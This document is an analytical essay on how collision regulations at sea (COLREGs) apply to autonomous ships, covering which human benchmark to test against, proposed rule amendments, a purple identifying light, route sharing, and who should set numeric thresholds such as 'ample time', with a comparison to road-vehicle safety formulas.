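Investigators also know the outcome. If the *Cuyahoga* had narrowly avoided the collision, the captain's mistake would have been the same, but there might never have been an inquiry. Accident reports therefore show how mariners can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

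### Which human standard should a machine meet?

A tester could judge an autonomous vessel against average practice, a competent and careful officer, the written rule or the collision rate of crewed ships. Two manoeuvres in the worked encounter show how much these standards differ.

| Benchmark | 16° to starboard at 5.7 miles (CPA 0.79 miles) | 30° to port at 4 miles (CPA 1.04 miles) |
|---|---|---|
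| Average passing distance | Passes in Norway, falls short in Bornholmsgat | Passes in both |
| Competent, careful officer | Probably passes | Fails without a good reason |
| Written rule | Doubtful, because the turn may not be "readily apparent" | Fails if there was room to avoid crossing ahead |
| Collision rate | No collision to count | No collision to count |

Average practice is the easiest to measure, but it would let software copy bad habits.

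The standard of a careful officer is closer to how courts reason. Conventus Law describes the case of the *Mancunium*, which hit the *Deepdale 2* after her navigators failed to control her in a flood tide. The judge found the *Mancunium* substantially to blame because her navigators had the necessary skill and had not used it. But competent officers disagree. *Modeling Navigator Awareness of COLREGs Interpretation Using Probabilistic Curve Fitting* reports a survey of 101 licensed navigators and notes that encounters on the border between head-on and crossing often produce inconsistent interpretations. A tester would therefore need a panel of officers and a range of acceptable answers.

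Owners have a legal reason to prefer the written rule. *A crash course in COLREGs* (Poling, 2024) explains that American courts presume a ship that broke a navigational rule was at fault, unless its owner proves that the breach could not have contributed to the accident. But if the tester takes "readily apparent" to mean at least 30 degrees, 99% of the head-on turns in the Norwegian data fail. Software doesn't get tired, so it may be reasonable to ask more of it, but that goes beyond equivalence with a conventional ship.

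A collision rate measures harm directly, but it takes a long time to estimate. If crewed ships collided once in 100,000 encounters, an autonomous ship would need about 300,000 encounters without a collision to show that it was at least as safe. At the *Suzaku*'s rate of encounters, that would take more than six years of continuous sailing. Near misses would provide more data, since Rothblum and colleagues cite estimates of about 600 for every accident. But a ship that never gave way could still have a good record because other ships kept clear of it.

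The best test would use the written rules to decide which vessel gives way and on which side, and a panel of careful officers to judge timing and distance. It would then check those judgements against collision and near-miss counts in service. What mariners do on average is most useful for predicting how the other ship will act.

### Meeting a vessel that follows the rules literally

There is little direct evidence of how officers respond to autonomous vessels. The AIS studies describe crewed traffic, so they can only suggest where an autonomous vessel that follows the rules literally might surprise people.

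In the 2008 study of Dover Strait ferries, fast cargo ships that had to give way to a ferry changed course in 91% of encounters, but slow ones did so in only 19%. Some of the slow ships' officers may have expected the ferry to go round them, which the Gothenburg ferry officer told Porathe was normal. Software that held the ferry's course until seven minutes before a collision, as DNV's example formula allows, would not make the early turn such an officer was waiting for.

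Both ships might then act late and at the same time. Zhao, Price and colleagues note in *The Uncertainty and Uncoordination of Mariners' Behaviour in Collision Avoidance at Sea* that many collisions happen because one ship turns right and the other left when they are already close. Rotterdam's officers could be similarly surprised if they overtook an autonomous vessel that did not make room.

Literal compliance could also help. A 30-degree turn is much easier to notice on radar than the average 8-degree turn in head-on encounters in Bornholmsgat, and an officer who sees the turn early has less need to guess.

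Testers could measure both effects with linked bridge simulators. Officers would meet the same ship in the same encounters, but software would steer it in some runs and an experienced crew in others, and the officers wouldn't know which. The testers would record when the officers turned, in which direction, and whether they tried to call the other ship. Repeating the runs after telling the officers when the ship was autonomous would show whether they give it more room or start to rely on it to move out of the way.

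## Should the rules be rewritten for machines, and who should set the missing numbers?

If a vessel can obey the COLREGs and still surprise nearby crews, either the rules or the software could change. Proposals range from leaving the treaty unchanged to rewriting its steering rules, but nearly all are based on the assumption that crewed and crewless ships will share the sea for a long time. IMO wrote the same assumption into the MASS Code. One of the Code's objectives is for all ships to "safely coexist without impeding or negatively impacting each other", and under the Code autonomous ships should follow the same COLREGs as conventional ships, with no privilege over them.

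States could give autonomous ships priority by adding them to the vessels that Rule 18 protects. But Rule 18 mostly protects vessels that have trouble getting out of the way, and an autonomous ship in good order can turn as well as a comparable crewed ship. Every yacht and trawler would also have to recognise that a ship was autonomous before giving way to it.

### Keep the text, or interpret it?

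Porathe, who wants general rules and precise algorithms, argues that ships with human crews need a small number of common rules that everyone at sea knows and obeys. That is the best reason to keep the present text. But mixed traffic depends on ships applying the rules in the same way, and common wording does not guarantee this, because two manufacturers can program the same sentence differently.

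In a 2021 review of its treaties, summarised by Hannaford and colleagues, IMO favoured interpretations of the existing rules or equivalent arrangements for crewed ships with automated support. For remotely controlled ships, it also considered amendments an option, and for fully autonomous ships it considered them necessary. Even then, it wanted the COLREGs to keep as much of their present content as possible.

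IMO can already interpret the rules without amending them. In *A study on the development and trend of COLREGs*, Dong, Li and Tu (2023) list eight circulars that IMO's safety committee issued between 1982 and 2017, on subjects such as "not to impede" and the placing of sidelights. They find that official interpretations concentrate on technical details and explain little about the key provisions. None of the listed circulars defines "ample time".

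Some national authorities have gone further. According to BMT's *Maritime Autonomous Ship Systems*, the body that certifies British defence shipping has produced a guide to the COLREGs for developers, owners and operators of autonomous vessels. The guide sets out the functions a compliant system needs, derived from first principles. Such a guide can make British projects more consistent, but it does not bind developers in other countries or inform officers on foreign ships.

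A machine-readable annex would be stricter still. It might contain something like DNV's temporal-logic formulas. If it were part of the treaty, every correction would have to go through the amendment procedure, and the seven past rounds of amendments took 18 to 25 months to come into force after adoption. An annex for machines alone would be easier to revise, but a crewed ship and an autonomous one could then use different definitions in the same encounter.

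### What deck officers would change

In early 2021, Hannaford and colleagues asked 223 licensed deck officers about specific amendments to the rules. For each amendment, the officers chose the existing rule, the amended rule or "equal".

| Rule | Proposed change | Preferred the change | Preferred the existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Responsibility can pass to people ashore | 51% | 37% |
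| 7(a) | Risk of collision means a CPA of 0.5 miles and a TCPA of 6 minutes | 9% | 91% |
| 8(b) | A course change must be at least 15° | 6% | 93% |
| 8(d) | A safe distance is at least 0.5 miles | 9% | 88% |
| 10(b) | Autonomous ships must use special traffic lanes | 50% | 37% |
| 16 | Give way at 2 miles in open water, 1 mile in restricted water | 13% | 83% |
| 23(a) | Autonomous ships carry an extra identifying light | 72% | 21% |

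The comments show why most officers opposed fixed numbers. Half a mile, for example, is a very different margin for a sailing boat than for a loaded supertanker. These numbers were also poor, because Hannaford and colleagues took the figures for Rule 16 from the Nautical Institute's guideline on how far apart ships should pass and used them as the range at which a ship should act.

The numbers also conflict with one another. In the worked encounter, where own ship must give way to a target crossing from starboard, she must act at 2 miles under the Rule 16 figure, but there is no risk of collision under the Rule 7 figures until about a minute later. If she then made the smallest turn that Rule 8(b) allowed, 15 degrees, she would pass 0.22 miles from the target, less than half the "safe distance" in Rule 8(d). She would need to turn about 35 degrees to pass at that distance. Whoever sets the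 thresholds has to test them together, because figures that each look reasonable can be impossible to follow in combination.

Dong and colleagues want a deeper revision. They point out that the rules allow day shapes as small as 0.6 metres across, which a crew can recognise from no more than about a mile away. In the worked encounter, that would leave three and a half minutes to discover that the other ship has priority. A 300-metre ship needs about 2.1 miles for an emergency stop, slightly more than the 2-mile range of its fog signal. They would also revise the division between the rules for ships in sight of one another and those for ships in restricted visibility, since AIS can identify a vessel's type in any weather.

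Dong and colleagues' examples are persuasive about equipment, but less so about replacing the framework. Many small craft carry no AIS, and officers sometimes enter the wrong status. The larger problem, which they acknowledge, is that a restructured set of rules could leave old and new practices in conflict for years. During that time, the give-way vessel under one version might be the stand-on vessel under the other.

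### A purple light

Porathe proposes that ships in autonomous mode show a purple all-round light at the masthead and an "A" beside their AIS symbol, so that other crews can allow for behaviour that differs from a human officer's. The COLREGs prescribe no purple lights, and Rule 20 already permits extra lights that nobody could mistake for the prescribed ones. An owner might therefore be able to fit a purple light today, though it would have no agreed meaning.

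The purple light for autonomous ships is the most popular change in the survey, but it could weaken the shared expectations it is meant to support. If officers keep further away when they see it, autonomous ships gain an informal privilege. Some officers will instead cross in front of them if they learn that these ships always yield. Either way, the other ship in a crossing may stop doing what the software predicts.

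In arguing for the light, Porathe also assumes that autonomous ships will follow the rules predictably, but concedes that they may not if their sensors classify "restricted visibility" differently from people. The light would show that software is steering, but not which thresholds the software uses. It would also have to change whenever a person took over. Testing officers' reactions in linked bridge simulators would be sensible before making the light compulsory.

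### Sharing intended routes

Porathe also proposes that ships broadcast their next few waypoints. In the English Channel collision described earlier, a line on the radar screen showing the intended turn might have corrected the pilot's mistake about where the ferry was going. Eleven officers, pilots and traffic controllers tried route exchange in a simulation of the Humber Estuary in 2014 and were mostly positive, although such a small trial is better evidence of whether the idea is usable than of whether it prevents collisions.

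Zaccone and Martelli (2023), in *Interaction between COLREG-compliant collision avoidance systems in a multiple MASS scenario*, expect that cooperation between ships could eventually replace the COLREGs. Until then, they expect that communication systems will be incompatible and ships will still need the rules. They simulated two ships with identical software, each replanning every minute without knowing the other's plan. They ran each of six scenarios 2,000 times, and the ships stayed at least half a mile apart in 92 to 99% of runs. In the worst overtaking run, the ships were only about 20 metres apart at their closest. Sharing routes might have prevented some of these failures, but Zaccone and Martelli did not repeat the runs with routes shared.

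Equipment for exchanging routes is coming. In May 2026, IMO adopted performance standards for the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), which ABS's *Brief* (2026) describes as an alternative to AIS. Route exchange would be most useful before a risk of collision arises, when ships can still adjust their plans freely. Once that risk exists, it cannot replace the rules, because a yacht may have no receiver and a ship may have to abandon its published route to avoid a third vessel. An officer who relied on the published route could then be worse off than one who had never seen it.

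### How a standard becomes a rule

The software would still need numbers under any of these proposals. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, from standards, which get much of their content afterwards, when a court applies them. A speed limit is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow argued that rules take more effort to write but are worth it when the same situation comes up often.

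The COLREGs contain both rules, such as the 22.5-degree limit for overtaking, and standards, such as "ample time". Norton Rose Fulbright's *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping* describes a legal tradition of rules that people interpret, with subjective standards throughout. A human officer can apply a standard without stating a figure, but a planner needs a threshold, a cost function or a trained network, each of which settles in advance how the planner will respond. The developer therefore turns the standard into a rule for that ship, intentionally or not.

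Norton Rose Fulbright illustrates the difficulty with the 2015 collision between the *Ever Smart* and the *Alexandra I* outside the channel to Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. One ship was leaving the channel and the other was waiting to enter. The English trial court and the Court of Appeal held that the narrow-channel rule displaced the crossing rules, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 2021. A program that followed the Court of Appeal's 2018 judgment would have needed an update three years later, even though the text of the COLREGs had not changed.

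Permitted exceptions are harder to encode than either rules or standards. Roche, a partner at the same law firm, names the departures allowed by Rule 2 among the main doubts about whether autonomous vessels can comply. Hannaford and colleagues' survey included a definition under which a ship could depart from the rules at a CPA of 0.5 miles and a TCPA of 6 minutes, but only 15% of the officers preferred it. At six minutes in the worked encounter, own ship can still pass half a mile clear with an ordinary turn to starboard, so she does not need to depart from the rules. The figures measure how close the danger is, but Rule 2 also requires the departure to be necessary, which depends on what other manoeuvres remain.

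A designer can compare the available manoeuvres, rank the duties or call a person. All three follow Rule 2 more closely than a fixed trigger does, but someone still has to choose the predictions, priorities or warning time. Dong and colleagues cite a more radical answer from the sociologist Belcher, who argued in 2002 that deleting provisions that do not work in practice would be better than continuing to add interpretations. Deleting Rule 2 would make software easier to verify, but it would also require the software to follow the other rules even when doing so would lead to a collision.

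### Two reasonable numbers, one close call

Suppose own ship's developer decides that "early" means six minutes before the closest point of approach. The target is also autonomous, and its developer has adopted DNV's example, which lets a stand-on vessel act from seven minutes before that point. Both figures are defensible in theory.

At seven minutes, the target sees no sign of a turn and halves her speed to let own ship pass ahead. A minute later, own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard to pass behind her, as planned. If both changes take effect immediately and neither ship acts again, they pass about 100 metres apart, because each manoeuvre cancels most of the other's effect. The target's change of speed alone would have given a CPA of 0.63 miles, and own ship's turn alone 0.44 miles.

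Good software would detect this and replan, but by then both ships would have lost some of the time they had to act. The danger comes from the mismatch. If own ship had acted at 12 minutes, the standard in Bonser's proposed test, the target would have had no reason to slow down.

Some thresholds, such as the width of the head-on sector and the moment when a stand-on vessel may act, have to match between ships because they determine what each ship can be expected to do. Preferred passing distances can differ. If one ship's preferred distance is one mile and another's is two, they can usually meet safely as long as each acts early and in the expected direction.

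### Who answers for the number?

On a conventional ship, the master often sets the missing numbers, for example in standing orders like those Woerner and colleagues used as a source. A watchkeeper can ask the master about these orders. On an autonomous ship, someone who has never been aboard may choose the numbers instead.

| Who sets the threshold | Which ships share it | Who can challenge it | Fit with local practice |
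|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Those using one product | Customers and assessors, if they can see it | Good, if the developer studies each area |
| Classification society | Those it classes | Anyone, if the society publishes it | Usually general |
| Flag administration | Those approved on the same terms | The applicant, and the public only if the state publishes it | Better at home than abroad |
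| Navy | One fleet or class of vessel | Mostly officials inside the navy | May give way to the mission |
| IMO | Potentially all ships | Member states, in open debate | Needs room for local figures |

Delegations agreed in IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) that a master may delegate tasks but not the overriding responsibility for the ship. A master ashore could therefore be held responsible for a six-minute threshold that a programmer chose and an official approved. At the least, the master should know the figure and be able to order an earlier turn.

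Approval would not settle liability either, because Rule 2 preserves responsibility for neglecting good seamanship. A court could still find that six minutes was too late in the circumstances. A well-chosen threshold also would not excuse other failures. Marine Link notes that American courts have consistently treated misused sound signals and unanswered radio calls as grounds for liability.

If the treaty itself set a number, such as a Rule 16 requirement to act 12 minutes before the closest approach, a ship that turned ten seconds late would have broken a navigational rule. An American court would then presume that the ship was at fault. The same would apply to a ship with a human crew, which helps explain why officers who accept guidelines might still oppose writing them into law.

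Porathe notes that, by local custom, the ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør and the fast ferry from Gothenburg tend to keep out of everyone's way. A system that went on learning at sea could follow such customs closely. But Porathe doubts that IMO would accept such a system, because its behaviour could keep changing after an authority certified it.

### The same problem on the road

Road law has its own "ample time". Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a driver must keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye turned this into a formula, as part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

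d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind responds after a time ρ, during which it may have an acceleration of up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the response time is one second, a is 2 metres per second squared and B is 8. If b is 4, the safe distance is 103 metres. If b is 6, it falls to 60. The formula is exact, but an engineer cannot work out which value of b to use from the phrase "sufficient distance". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left such values to regulators. Choosing them, like choosing a CPA, means deciding how much risk to accept, how much bad behaviour by others to allow for, and how far to slow traffic for a wider margin. Exceptions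 to the rules are also a problem for both cars and vessels. A car, for example, may have to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry.

Ships raise further difficulties. On the road, only the car behind has to apply the formula, and the driver in front need not know its values. When two ships cross, both must agree on who gives way and roughly when. A stand-on ship that slows down too early to let the other pass breaks Rule 17, whereas a car with priority may usually slow down to let another in. Braking is also a much worse fallback at sea. At 8 metres per second squared, the car in front stops in 56 metres, while Dong and colleagues' 300-metre ship needs almost 4 kilometres.

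A government can impose one set of values on every car that uses its roads, but on the high seas each ship answers mainly to its own flag state. Two ships in the same encounter may therefore have different regulators.

### Dividing up the decision

That difference is a good reason for IMO to set the thresholds that ships have to share. It could leave the wording of the COLREGs unchanged and publish the thresholds as an interpretation for both crewed and autonomous ships, with a margin of doubt around each boundary. This would address the officers' main objection better than an amendment would, because a crew or court could still depart from the figures when circumstances required it.

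Passing distances should vary more. Coastal states and port authorities are better placed than flag administrations to propose them, at least for their own waters. In the Norwegian area planned for the container ship *Yara Birkeland*, traffic controllers asked ships to change their plans 623 times in 2015. Local thresholds would be better based initially on the controllers' records than on a rule of thumb for the open sea. Flag administrations could then check that each ship used the published figures, and developers could add margins for ships that turn slowly or have weak radar.

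The revision of the MASS Code is a suitable place for IMO to begin. In May, its safety committee assigned six sub-committees to help with the revision, including the one on navigation, communications and search and rescue. The committee is due to decide at its December session what to ask of them.
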